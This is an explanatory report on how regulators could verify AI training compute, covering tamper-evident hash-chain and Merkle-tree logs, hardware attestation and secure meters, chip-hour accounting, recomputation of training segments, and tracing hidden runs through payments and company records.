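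## Tamper-evident records of compute use in software

When an inspector follows up an alarm, the operator will answer from its own records. That answer is more credible if the operator could not have rewritten the records after being questioned. Software can help by making the records tamper-evident. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines a tamper-evident measure as one that lets an inspector notice tampering quickly and cheaply but does not prevent it.

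Utility companies commonly provide meters that their customers trust. *Consumer Side Resource Accounting in the Cloud* points out that cloud computing has no equivalent, because cloud providers take their own measurements. A seal on an electricity meter shows whether anyone has opened it, and software can similarly show whether anyone has altered readings already in a record. But software cannot guarantee that the readings were correct when they were recorded if the operator controls the machine.

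### Linking entries in a hash chain

A hash function turns data of any length into a number of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a widely used one, produces 32-byte hashes. The same data always produce the same hash, and a small change in the data produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different pieces of data with the same SHA-256 hash.

In a hash chain, each hash depends on the new entry and on the hash before it. Suppose a data centre with 16,000 chips records its chip-hours every day. If all the chips run all day, the total is 384,000. With H as the hash function, the logging software calculates:

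- h1 = H("Day 1: 384,000 chip-hours")
- h2 = H(h1, "Day 2: 384,000 chip-hours")
- h3 = H(h2, "Day 3: 384,000 chip-hours")

The last hash depends on all three entries. If the operator later changes the second entry to 84,000 chip-hours, h2 and h3 will both change. An inspector who kept a copy of h3 can recalculate the chain from the altered entries and see that the result does not match. If the inspector also kept h1 and h2, the mismatch at h2 shows that the change is in the second entry.

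After changing the entry, the operator can recalculate h2 and h3 to make the chain consistent again. Only someone with a copy of the old h3, such as the inspector, can detect the change.

The cryptographers Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta proposed linking records in this way in 1991 to prove when a document existed. Later that decade, Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey designed a log that protects its older entries even after an intruder takes over the machine. The software authenticates each entry with a secret key, derives the next key from it using a calculation that nobody can reverse, and deletes the old key. An intruder finds only the current key, which cannot be used to forge earlier entries. The design is much weaker against an operator that wants to falsify its own log, because the operator could keep a copy of the first key.

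### Proving that one entry belongs to the log

A log of chip readings can become very long. If 10,000 chips each produce one reading a second for 100 days, the number of entries is:

10,000 × 86,400 × 100 = 8.64 × 10^10

With a hash chain, an inspector who wanted to check a reading from the first day would have to recalculate nearly all the hashes after it. A Merkle tree, named after the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. For a log of four entries, the software:

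1. calculates a hash for each entry: A, B, C and D
2. combines them in pairs: AB = H(A, B) and CD = H(C, D)
3. combines the results into a single hash, the root: H(AB, CD)

To prove that the third entry is in the log, the operator gives the inspector the entry and the hashes D and AB. The inspector calculates C from the entry, CD from C and D, and the root from AB and CD. If the result matches a root the inspector already holds, the entry was in the log when the operator calculated that root.

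Two hashes are enough for four entries, and each doubling of the log adds only one more. The number 8.64 × 10^10 lies between 2^36 and 2^37, so a proof for the log of 10,000 chips takes 37 hashes:

37 × 32 bytes = 1,184 bytes, or about 1.2 kilobytes

At 100 bytes per entry, the log itself would fill about 8.6 terabytes, but the operator stores it. An inspector who received a new root every hour for 100 days would have 2,400 roots, which take up about 77 kilobytes.

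A proof directly discloses only one entry. But some readings have few possible values (utilisation might be a whole number from 0 to 100), so an inspector could hash every possible reading and look for a match with a neighbouring entry's hash. The software can prevent this by adding a random number to each entry before hashing it.

### Signed checkpoints and outside witnesses

At regular intervals, the operator can publish a checkpoint with the log's current root, the number of entries and the time. The operator signs the checkpoint with a private key and sends it to outside witnesses, such as a regulator, an auditor and a university. Anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. The witnesses do not need to see the log, so the operator can keep the readings in it confidential.

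Several witnesses are better than one because a dishonest operator might show different logs to different people. If the regulator and the auditor compare checkpoints and find different roots for the same number of entries, the operator's signatures prove that it kept two versions of the log.

A witness also needs to know that each new version of the log still contains everything in the previous one. Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach showed in 2009 how the keeper of a log can prove this efficiently with a tree of hashes. For a log of 8.64 × 10^10 entries, this takes a few dozen hashes, so a witness could demand a proof with every checkpoint.

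The operator can still alter entries it has made since the last checkpoint. With hourly checkpoints and 10,000 chips, this is up to 36 million readings. Shorter intervals reduce this number but require more messages to the witnesses.

Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, already uses Merkle trees and signed checkpoints. Website owners can search the logs for certificates that others obtained for their sites without permission. Major browsers reject a certificate without evidence that it was submitted to a log, so an unlogged certificate is of little use. A compute log lacks this advantage because a model works just as well if its training was not logged.

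### Unaltered, complete, true and tied to a machine

An investigator who relies on a compute record needs it to have four separate properties.

| Property | What it rules out | What provides it |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered since entry | Somebody changes or deletes an old entry | Hashes, with copies held by witnesses |
| Complete | Somebody leaves out readings, jobs or chips | Numbered entries, counters that only rise, witnesses and a full list of chips |
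| True when entered | Somebody enters a false reading | A meter that the operator cannot control |
| Tied to a particular machine | Somebody uses readings from another machine, or from none | A secret key inside that machine's hardware |

Logging software can provide the first property on almost any computer. Completeness is harder to provide, but witnesses can help without reading the log. If 10,000 chips should each produce one reading a second, each hourly checkpoint should add 36 million entries. An operator that stopped the logging software for half an hour would be 18 million entries short and would have to invent readings to fill the gap.

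A counter inside each chip could expose work missing from a developer's log, provided it keeps a running total that nobody can reset. In the earlier example, the developer's 16,000 A100s each performed about 7.5 × 10^20 FLOP in ten weeks. If the log included only pre-training, it would account for about 5.9 × 10^20 FLOP per chip, and the counter would reveal the missing 1.6 × 10^20 FLOP. The developer would then have to explain what those operations were for, since some might have nothing to do with training the model.

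Neither method reveals a chip that was never logged. O'Gara and colleagues warn that developers may report selectively unless an inspector knows which chips belong to the cluster and how they are connected. A complete record therefore depends on a list of hardware that the logging software cannot produce by itself.

Logging software cannot establish that a reading was true if the operator controls its source. An operator could set its software to record 30% utilisation from the first day when the real figure was 40%, and the hashes would preserve the false figure. O'Gara and colleagues make the same point about secure modules, small components that store keys and sign data. Even if a module signs correctly, its output is only as trustworthy as the data it receives.

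If the operator can copy the logging software and its key, the software cannot establish which machine a reading came from. One computer could then produce logs for a hundred chips that do not exist, or label an idle chip's readings as a busy chip's.

A log that guarantees only the first property is still useful to an investigator, because it prevents a developer from inventing a new history after an inquiry begins, when the developer knows which other evidence that history has to match. A developer that finds an honest mistake can add a correction, and the log will preserve both entries in order as evidence of the developer's good faith.

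### Attestation and secure boot

To tie a record to a machine, a chip needs a secret key that its owner cannot copy. Attestation uses such a key to sign a statement of what software the machine is running. It works with secure boot, which prevents a chip from running firmware (its lowest-level software) that lacks a valid signature from the manufacturer. Many chips also block older firmware versions, which may contain known flaws.

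O'Gara and colleagues describe how a chip could sign measurements of its own activity. Combined with secure boot and attestation, a check would go roughly as follows:

1. The chip generates a private key that never leaves it, and a public registry lists the matching public key with the chip's owner.
2. When the chip starts, secure boot checks the signature on the firmware.
3. The chip calculates a hash of the monitoring software that it has loaded.
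4. The inspector sends the chip a random number.
5. The chip signs the random number, the software's hash and the latest readings.
6. The inspector checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved software.

The random number prevents the operator from replaying an old answer. If every check succeeds, the inspector knows that the readings came from the approved software on a registered chip, but does not yet know whether the counters were correct or whether the registry includes every chip.

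The signing usually takes place in a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor whose contents the machine's other software cannot read or change. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), Petrie and Aarne describe how two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, are using these environments to create credible records of how a model was trained. In EQTY Lab's approach, keys in the processor and the AI chip sign a record of the software the machine loads first. A temporary key then signs all the data and code that follow. An auditor who receives the full logs can check them against the signatures.

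Attestation makes a training record harder to falsify, but it does not force anyone to make one. Petrie and Aarne note that a developer could run other software on the same machines without recording it. Attestation can therefore support an honest developer's account of a declared run, but the lack of an attested record does not show that no run took place.

The technology was also not ready for large clusters in April 2025. Nvidia had released an early version of its protected mode for AI chips, but it worked only within a single machine, and a frontier training run uses thousands. O'Gara and colleagues explain that the H100 has hardware to encrypt data travelling between the chip and the rest of its computer. Protecting a job that uses several chips would probably also require encryption hardware for the direct links between them.

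Researchers have shown that people with physical access to a machine can sometimes defeat secure boot and trusted execution environments. Nvidia did not claim that its protected mode would withstand sophisticated physical tampering. Petrie and Aarne think this limited security may be enough for domestic regulation, because a company would struggle to hide a major effort to attack its own chips. They think it is probably not enough against a sophisticated opponent with unrestricted access, such as a state that wants to cheat on a treaty. By that reasoning, attestation would be useful under the EU and American state laws sooner than under an international agreement.

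### What a monitor needs from the hardware

To use Rahman and Tajdari's training classifier on an operator's own chips, an inspector would need three guarantees that software alone cannot provide. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* lists them:

- **Protected readings.** The monitoring program has to read the counters through a path that the operator cannot alter.
- **A signed channel.** The chip has to sign the readings with a key held in hardware before they travel to the inspector. One-time numbers in the messages would prevent replays.
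- **An attested monitor.** Secure boot and attestation have to cover the monitoring program, so that the operator cannot replace it with one that labels everything as inference.

The protected readings would do much to ensure that the record was accurate when entered. The signed channel would show which machine the record came from, and attestation would show that nobody had changed the program that produced it. None of the three would reveal a chip that the inspector did not know about.

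### Research on verifiable bills for rented computing

Cloud customers have a milder version of the same problem, since they cannot easily check their bills. Vyas Sekar and Petros Maniatis argued in 2011 that customers should be able to verify that they used the resources they were paying for. ALIBI, a prototype that followed in 2013, put a small monitor beneath the provider's software to track each customer's memory and processor use.

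ALIBI relied on a trusted platform module, a security chip that records which software a computer has started. Tople, Park and colleagues (2019) objected in *VERICOUNT* that both sides still had to trust the entire Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, including the part that runs virtual machines. The kernel has millions of lines of code, any of which might contain an error.

Their own system measured programs inside Intel's SGX, a trusted execution environment built into many of the company's processors. It added only 542 lines to the code that both sides had to trust. On real SGX hardware, metering slowed programs by an average of 3.6% compared with running them in SGX without it.

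*AccTEE* (Goltzsche, Nieke and colleagues, 2019) also relied on SGX, but counted a program's instructions instead of measuring its running time. The same program can take longer on a slower machine, and the operator can delay an SGX program's requests for the time. The system also tracked memory and the data flowing in and out, and added at most 10% overhead. The customer and the cloud provider both had to trust SGX and the metering software inside it.

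In *S-FaaS*, Alder, Asokan and colleagues (2018) measured time, memory and network traffic for services that charge customers for running short pieces of code. Since they couldn't rely on the computer's clock, they ran two processes side by side in the protected area. One did the customer's work while the other counted processor cycles. If the operating system interrupted the work, the count stopped until the work resumed. The measurements slowed standard test programs by less than 6.3%.

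These results show that trustworthy metering can add little overhead, but the systems ran on ordinary processors. The version of SGX that Goltzsche and colleagues used had 93 megabytes of protected memory for programs, and programs that needed more could run much slower. The parameters of the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example take up 140 gigabytes, about 1,500 times as much. The measured overheads are therefore a poor guide to the overhead of metering on AI chips.

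Incentives also differ under a reporting law. A cloud provider that cheats on a bill will overstate what the customer used. Alder and colleagues protect customers against this, but they accept that the provider can interrupt the counting process so that some time goes uncounted. They consider this harmless, because the provider would only be undercharging. A developer that runs its own data centre and wants to stay below a reporting threshold would want some time to go uncounted. The design does stop customers from understating their use, so it would be more suitable for a cloud provider monitoring its tenants than for a regulator monitoring operators.

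Recent work on metering AI hardware also concentrates on overstatement. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) proposes a standard measure of how much computation a cluster can deliver, for a system that assigns work to many suppliers. Suppliers have an incentive to exaggerate their capacity, so the proposal requires unpredictable spot checks and is designed to make exaggeration unprofitable. It doesn't measure how much computation the chips actually performed, which is what a reporting law depends on. But its requirement that operators disclose all the raw inputs and coefficients, so that outsiders can recalculate the result, would be useful to a regulator.

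### Building the meter into the hardware

O'Gara and colleagues use the term hardware-enabled mechanisms for features of AI hardware that help verify or enforce rules about its use. The most relevant one for compute records is a secure meter, which would count arithmetic operations without letting users reset the count. Users can reset existing counters because manufacturers designed them to help programmers find faults and improve performance.

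The meter's total also has to survive a loss of power, or an operator could erase it by switching the chip off. Flash memory keeps its contents without power, but it is too slow to record every operation and wears out if written to often. O'Gara and colleagues suggest saving the total at regular intervals, such as once an hour. A capacitor, which stores a little electricity, would run the chip long enough to save the latest total if the power failed.

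*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a more ambitious design, which would seal each AI chip in an enclosure with a second, simpler processor. This "guarantee processor" would sit between the chip and the rest of the computer, where it could observe the data and instructions passing in both directions. It could then sign a statement that the chip had performed no more than a certain number of operations, without disclosing the model or the data.

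A tamper-evident enclosure would show an inspector that somebody had opened it, while a tamper-responsive one would also disable the chip. Petrie and Aarne consider tamper evidence sufficient for verifying past use, as long as nobody could tamper with many chips unnoticed. Disabling the chip is necessary only when a developer has to make guarantees about future use. A duty to report training compute mainly concerns past and current use, so the simpler, tamper-evident enclosure should usually be enough.

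It would also cause fewer practical problems. Technicians regularly repair or replace AI chips in large clusters, and a sealed enclosure makes this harder. The chips also use hundreds of watts, so the enclosure has to let the heat out without leaving an opening for an attacker. If the enclosure disabled the chip in response to tampering, even rare false alarms could disrupt a training run on thousands of chips.

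Replacing a component of existing machines would be faster than redesigning the chips. Petrie and Aarne suggest the network card, which handles the traffic between each machine and the rest of the cluster. Some data centres already fit cards from other manufacturers. A network card can observe work that many machines share, and it may be able to read the AI chip's memory. However, an operator could separate an added component from the chip more easily than one built into it.

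**Progress by 2026.** Developers of these designs have built a prototype that measures power use, but no full system exists yet. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* said on-chip metering still needed research and development. It called the existing counters the cheapest option and the weakest against an operator that wants to cheat. Two months later, Rahman and Tajdari presented their three guarantees as conditions still to be met.

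Deployment would take years even with the manufacturers' help. Petrie and Aarne estimate that it would take one to four years to add new hardware to all the leading chip designs, then 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to become uncompetitive for frontier training. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from the time manufacturers start work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a similar estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for sufficiently wide use.

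The mechanisms also raise concerns about privacy and government power. In the 1990s, the US National Security Agency developed the Clipper chip, which would have allowed government agencies to listen to encrypted telephone calls. Critics objected to the surveillance and found weaknesses in the technology, and few people used it. O'Gara and colleagues accept that governments could misuse a system for monitoring AI chips, and that hackers would have a reason to attack it. They recommend limiting it to the most powerful hardware and to narrowly defined data. A signed compute total fits the limit on data fairly well, since it reveals much less than the code or the training data would.

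*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that regulators should aim for tamper-evident hardware instead of waiting for chips that nobody can tamper with. It compares this approach to the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors try to detect violations of nuclear agreements but cannot physically prevent them. The argument is persuasive for reporting laws, where a regulator can investigate after it finds a broken seal. But manufacturers still sell many AI chips without this protection, and until those chips go out of use, records from secure meters will cover only part of the hardware that a developer could train on.

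## Checking declared runs by chip-hour totals and recomputation

Until secure meters are common, an inspector will mostly have to work from the operator's own declaration of what its chips did. The inspector can check it in two ways. Compute accounting compares the chip-hours the declared jobs needed with the chip-hours the operator had available. Recomputation repeats small parts of a declared training run to see whether they produce the declared results. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* noted that the EU, the United States and the UK all lacked an independent technical way to verify training compute.

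### Adding up the chip-hours

Suppose an operator has 10,000 H100 chips. In 30 days they provide:

10,000 × 30 × 24 = 7.2 million chip-hours

The operator declares three kinds of work, including the training of the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples.

| Entry | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Pre-training the model (6.3 × 10^24 FLOP at 40% utilisation) | 4.42 million |
| Answering users' requests | 1.58 million |
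| Small experiments | 0.50 million |
| Total declared | 6.50 million |
| Unexplained | 0.70 million |

If the chips spent the unexplained hours training another model at 40% utilisation, they could have performed:

700,000 × 3,600 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.40 ≈ 10^24 FLOP

This is a tenth of the EU threshold, so the operator would need ten such months to train a reportable model in secret. An operator with 100,000 chips and the same share of unexplained hours would need only one month. An inspector should therefore limit the number of unexplained hours rather than their percentage. At 40% utilisation, reaching the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million H100-hours.

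Chips sometimes break down or wait for work, so unexplained hours do not prove a hidden run. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper for the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest metering the electricity supplied to each server. The inspector could then count only the hours when the chips were active.

An operator that wants to hide a run has a reason to exaggerate how long its declared jobs took. If the pre-training job above really ran at 50% utilisation, it needed only 3.54 million chip-hours. The other 0.88 million declared chip-hours, which exceed the hours the operator left unexplained, could have supplied about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP of secret training.

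To prevent this, the inspector can give credit only for the hours that an efficient job would have needed:

hours credited = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × assumed utilisation)

Assuming a high utilisation leaves less room to hide work, but it also penalises honest operators whose jobs run slowly. If the inspector assumes 50% and the job ran at 40%, an honest operator cannot account for 0.88 million chip-hours. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend assuming the best utilisation operators can achieve in practice, and helping slower operators reach it. This is easier for training than for other work, since utilisation ranges from below 1% to about 90% across all the jobs AI chips do.

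The inspector could instead estimate the number of operations from power use. Baker and colleagues thought this might be possible with small errors for a given type of job, but later measurements by Kimpson and colleagues suggest it is harder. The inspector could also check whether the power pattern in each hour matches a declared job, as Kimpson and colleagues did for a single chip with a current probe. However, an operator might still be able to fit a job into fewer hours without changing its power pattern.

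Operators could also pad their declarations by listing the same job twice or by submitting code that includes calculations the chips never performed. Duplicates are fairly easy to look for, but Baker and colleagues expect the unperformed calculations to be harder to find because the inspector has to analyse the code.

Some of the unexplained hours would matter less if the chips could not take part in a large training run. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart discuss dividing chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections within each group and very slow ones outside it. Such a group could answer users' requests but could not efficiently exchange the updates ordinary training needs. They think operators could do this with minor changes to existing technology. The low-communication training methods described earlier might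 weaken the restriction, so the limit on outside traffic would have to be very low.

### The list of chips

Compute accounting, like a log, depends on a complete list of the operator's chips. Another 1,000 unlisted chips would give the operator in the example 720,000 chip-hours in 30 days, slightly more than the unexplained remainder.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes an international directory of chips and their owners. Tracking would start at the factories, since fewer than two dozen in the world could make sufficiently advanced chips in 2023. Owners would report every resale or loss, and inspectors would check a random sample of serial numbers to confirm that those chips were still where the directory listed them.

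The directory would be hard to complete for older chips. Manufacturers had sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips by 2023, and Shavit warns that governments may be unable to locate many of them. Scher and Thiergart still consider tracking chips more reliable than searching for secret data centres, partly because distributed training lets several small sites do the work of a large one. Inspectors could start counting the chips at known sites immediately if operators let them in.

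### Re-running parts of a training run

The accounts also depend on the declared jobs being real. In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), Jia, Yaghini and colleagues developed a way to check a training run without repeating all of it. They wanted to settle disputes over who had trained a model, and to let a company check work that it had outsourced. Their method has four main steps:

1. During training, the developer regularly saves the model's parameters. Each saved copy is a checkpoint, and the training between two checkpoints is a segment.
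2. The developer also records the data and settings for each segment, then commits to the whole record with a digital signature so that it cannot change the record later.
3. The inspector chooses some segments, loads the checkpoint at the start of each and repeats the training.
4. The inspector accepts a segment if the result is close enough to the next checkpoint.

The inspector must choose which segments to recompute after the developer has committed to the record. Otherwise, the developer could make those segments genuine and falsify the rest.

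If a fraction f of the segments is false, a randomly chosen segment is genuine with probability 1 − f. All k of the inspector's choices are genuine with probability (1 − f)^k, so the chance of finding at least one false segment is:

1 − (1 − f)^k

If 1% of the segments are false, 300 checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. If 10% are false, 29 checks are enough. These figures assume that the inspector chooses each segment independently and recognises every false segment it re-runs.

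The computation needed to check a run depends on how many segments the developer divides it into. If the 70-billion-parameter model's run has 30,000 segments, checking 300 of them repeats 1% of the training, which would take 1,000 H100s a little under two days at 40% utilisation. If the run has only 1,000 segments, checking 300 repeats 30% of the training. But more segments mean more checkpoints to store. At 140 gigabytes each, 30,000 checkpoints take up about 4,200 terabytes, not counting the extra data that many training methods need to resume.

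Random checks are unlikely to find a single false segment. If there is one among 30,000, 300 checks have only a 1% chance of finding it. A developer could exploit this by joining the beginning of one run to the end of another and presenting them as a single run. Only the segment at the join would be false, but the record could omit most of the compute that produced the final model. Inspectors therefore also need tests that take little enough compute to run on every segment.

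### From ownership disputes to rules on compute

To save effort, Jia and colleagues had the inspector re-run the segments in which the parameters changed most, rather than relying on random choice alone. A forged record was likely to contain unusually large jumps. They also argued that working backwards from a finished model to a plausible training history would take at least as much computation as training it. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) reports that other researchers soon found ways to get forged records past the original method with less computation.

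Shavit adapted proof-of-learning from ownership disputes to rules on large training runs, where the problem is harder. In an ownership dispute, the forger lacks the original training record and wants to spend less than the real developer did. A developer hiding a run from a regulator has the true record and may be willing to spend more than it did on the original run.

In Shavit's proposal, the chips help expose false training records. At random times, each chip's firmware copies the part of the model in its memory and stores a hash of that copy. The developer later has to produce a training record that explains every hash an inspector finds. The developer commits to its data and settings before training begins, when it cannot know which states of the model the chips will save.

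An inspector would only need to check a sample of the chips. Suppose each chip saves a hash once every ten days on average, and the inspector wants a 90% chance of catching a run that uses at least twice the compute limit. Shavit calculates that a company with 100,000 chips would need about 770 chip inspections a year if the limit is about 10^25 FLOP. If the limit is about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, 60 would be enough, because a larger run uses more chips or uses them for longer.

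A developer might also describe one long run as several short ones, each starting from the model the previous one produced. Shavit would require every run to start from random parameters that a public formula generates from a short number. The inspector can repeat the calculation, so the developer cannot pass off a partly trained model as a new one.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) extended this idea in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, which uses the term "proof of training data" for a method that shows which data produced a model. In their version, a hash of the whole dataset determines both the starting parameters and the order of the data. If the developer later changes even one bit of the dataset, the resulting order is completely different and no longer matches the checkpoints.

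They also found a test that the inspector can use on every segment. A model does unusually well on examples it has just seen, and this advantage fades as training continues. For each example, the inspector calculates:

memorisation = average loss on data the model never saw − loss on the example

In a genuine record, memorisation of a segment's data is usually highest at the checkpoint right after that segment. This peak is missing if the developer has invented the checkpoint, and if it has joined two runs, the later checkpoints show no memorisation of data from before the join. Testing 1% of the data in each segment takes about 1.3% as much compute as the original training.

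The tests worked well on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, and Choi and colleagues saw the same memorisation pattern in models of up to 1 billion. By the design formula, their GPT-2 run took about 6.5 × 10^18 FLOP, and the EU threshold is roughly 1.5 million times higher. The pattern became clearer in larger models, which is encouraging, but it weakened towards the end of training. Choi and colleagues call their methods an opening proposal and do not claim to have proved forgery impossible.

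For compute reporting, the most relevant deception is training on extra data without declaring it. The memorisation test cannot reveal this, because the inspector does not know which examples to try, but re-running the affected segment does. In the experiments, re-running exposed the addition of 50% more data of the same kind and of 5% more data of a different kind. Choi and colleagues concede that a developer could still add a modest amount of data to a few segments unnoticed. That would be a serious weakness in a search for forbidden data, but it matters less for measuring compute. Adding 50% more data to 1% of the segments raises the total by only 0.5%, far less than the 30% error that the European Commission allows.

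Reinforcement learning leaves a bigger gap because the model generates much of its data during training, so the developer cannot commit to the dataset in advance. An inspector could still re-run segments from saved data, but would lose the protection that the fixed order provides. Baker and colleagues suggest checking that the developer did not generate the data in a way that would help it forge the record. Synthetic data leaves a similar gap because recomputation can confirm that a model trained on certain text without showing how much compute was used to generate that text. The EU counts that compute. The inspector would also need the program that generated the data.

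### Why two honest runs differ

An inspector who correctly repeats a segment will rarely get exactly the developer's result. Computers round the result of each operation, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. If a computer keeps three significant figures, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000 because 1,004 is rounded down each time, while 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010 because 1,008 is rounded up. AI chips divide each sum among many small processors, which may finish in a different order each time. Different chips and software also divide the work differently.

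These differences grow over millions of training steps. According to *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026), two runs of the same procedure on the same machines produce different parameters, so an inspector who compares hashes of the results learns nothing from a mismatch. The inspector can still use a hash to check that nobody has altered a stored checkpoint, but not to confirm that the declared training produced it.

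Starting each check from the developer's own checkpoint helps, because the differences have only one segment in which to grow. The inspector then accepts a small error. Jia and colleagues set the limit separately for each combination of hardware, model and training method. Choi and colleagues measure the error relative to how far the parameters moved during the segment:

error = distance between the two results ÷ average distance moved

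If the original and repeated segments each move the parameters a distance of 10 and finish 0.2 apart, the error is 2%. With a higher allowed error, more forgeries pass, but fewer honest runs are wrongly rejected. In Choi and colleagues' experiments, hardware caused small differences compared with undeclared data, but nobody has shown this for a frontier run.

Developers could instead make their chips perform every calculation in a fixed order. *OVIG* (2026) says this kind of exact repetition is difficult to use in training systems designed for speed and can raise costs. It proposes comparing gradients, the calculated adjustments to the parameters, and measuring ordinary numerical variation to decide how large a difference to accept. To reduce the work of checking, the inspector examines only a small part of the evidence.

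The inspector also needs suitable hardware. Choi and colleagues suggest that if the developer used rare or very expensive machines, the inspector could ask the developer to repeat a segment and save checkpoints closer together. The inspector can then choose one of the shorter segments and repeat the process until a segment is small enough to check on the inspector's own machines.

Recomputation exposes the data and the model, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. Shavit proposes a "trusted cluster" of chips that both sides have examined and that have no connection to the outside world. The developer first gives the inspector only hashes of the files, then loads the files into the cluster, which reports whether the checks succeeded. Scher and Thiergart call such shared infrastructure "a tall order" between rival governments. A domestic regulator may have an easier task, since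 it need not satisfy a hostile state.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes AFTUNE, a system for customers who pay another company to fine-tune its private model. AFTUNE uses hashes to check that the stored data are unaltered, then repeats selected parts of the computation in a trusted execution environment. The customer can choose a few layers and training steps to check, so each check fits within the environment's limited memory. Running the checks in this environment keeps the model private, but the customer has to trust the hardware.

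### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof cryptographically shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A developer could commit to its data, starting parameters and finished model, then prove that a stated number of training steps on that data turns the starting parameters into the finished model. The inspector would learn the number of operations but not the model or the data. It would not need to repeat any training, and the guarantee would rest on mathematics instead of on tests that a forger might defeat.

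The main obstacle to cryptographic proofs of training is the large amount of extra computation the developer has to do for each operation in the run. Shavit concluded in 2023 that such methods were too inefficient for the most advanced models, and Choi and colleagues turned to statistical tests because cryptographic proofs of training were "impractically slow". *OVIG* still presents zero-knowledge proofs as attractive when an inspector needs high assurance, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* places cryptographic proof of training among the least mature of the 20 mechanisms it assesses. For now, regulators would have to rely on recomputation to check a large run.

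### Runs that nobody declared

Recomputation and zero-knowledge proofs can verify a training run that a developer discloses, but no improvement in these techniques will let them show that the developer carried out no other runs. Shavit makes this point about companies that voluntarily publish hashed training records. A developer could pass every test on a model trained with 0.8 × 10^25 FLOP while training a much larger one elsewhere.

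Compute accounting can fill this gap. If recomputation confirms the jobs that account for 6.5 million of the 7.2 million chip-hours in the example, the listed chips have only 0.7 million left for anything else. At 40% utilisation, that is enough to train a second model with at most about 10^24 FLOP. Scher and Thiergart describe this as the operator arguing that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation. Accounting also makes recomputation more reliable, because an operator with few spare chip-hours cannot carry out a forgery that requires many.

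Baker and colleagues divide the whole problem into four claims that an inspector has to verify:

- the operator describes its declared jobs accurately
- those jobs comply with the rules
- the operator's known clusters did no other large-scale work
- the operator has no undeclared clusters

Recomputation mainly supports the claim about accurate descriptions, and chip-hour accounting supports the claim about other work on known clusters. A cheating operator will target whichever claim is easiest to falsify, so the inspector's confidence in the overall result depends largely on the weakest check. The operator might also split a violation between spare hours on known chips and a small secret cluster, so Baker and colleagues suggest halving the limit for each. For a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the inspector would try to rule out 0.5 × 10^25 FLOP in each place.

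They describe six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle establish all four claims without the others.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep records of their own activity for confidential analysis | Suppliers may be untrustworthy, and operators may have to replace insecure chips |
| Network taps | Separate devices record the data passing between chips, and inspectors compare it with the declared work | Nobody has solved how to make this comparison reliably |
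| Analog sensors | Inspectors measure power use and re-run parts of declared jobs | It probably needs trusted clusters and new sensors |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations or false declarations | Loyal staff may keep quiet |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Staff may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Agencies gather evidence through human sources, computer networks and intercepted signals | Other countries cannot easily confirm it |

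The combination of accounting and recomputation belongs mostly to the analog-sensor layer. Network taps could supply similar evidence, but Baker and colleagues estimate that a single tap could fill a one-terabyte drive in 0.1 to 10 seconds, so inspectors would have to keep random samples or analyse the data immediately. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record what enters and leaves a cluster as raw evidence of its compute use, but expressly excludes the problem of undeclared chips.

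The six layers are a plan based on published research and 18 expert interviews. Baker and colleagues have not tested them as a system, and expect that operators could get around the three technical layers until research advances substantially. The layers that depend on people need no new technology, and an inspector can use them even when the hidden chips are not on any list.

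## Tracing a hidden run to the organisation behind it

An alarm from a power meter or a cloud provider's totals can lead an investigator to machines that may have carried out a training run. To identify the organisation that wanted the model, the investigator needs other evidence, such as contracts, payments, company registers, messages and witnesses. No regulator appears to have publicly traced an unreported training run so far. The closest examples are export control cases in which American prosecutors have traced AI chips through front companies.

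### From an account to an organisation

| Step | Who holds the record | What can break the chain | What can corroborate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account that ran the job | Cloud provider | The account belongs to a reseller, or an outsider uses it | Login addresses, support requests |
| Payer | Cloud provider, reseller, banks | The payer passes on somebody else's money | Bank transfers, company accounts |
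| Contracting company | Cloud provider, reseller, company register | An affiliate or a shell company signs | Premises, staff, tax filings, earlier business |
| Beneficial owner | Company registers, banks, KYC files | Nominees, or several layers of companies | Loans, shareholder agreements, who receives the profits |
| People who directed the training | Developer, affiliate | Shared logins, deleted messages | Changes to the code, witnesses |
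| Organisation that received the model | Developer, storage and network companies | The model stays in the affiliate's account | File transfers, matching parameters |

In the earlier example of a run on 16,000 A100 chips, the cloud provider's account records lead only to the reseller. The reseller can name the developer's affiliate, but the investigator needs the legal power to ask, and the reseller may be in another country.

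Payments can reveal more than contracts because a front company needs somebody else's money. In a Texas case, Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling Nvidia chips. Prosecutors said the company had almost no assets and had received more than $50 million in wire transfers from companies and people with links to China, according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025). The transfers showed sources of the money, but prosecutors did not say what the final users were doing with the chips.

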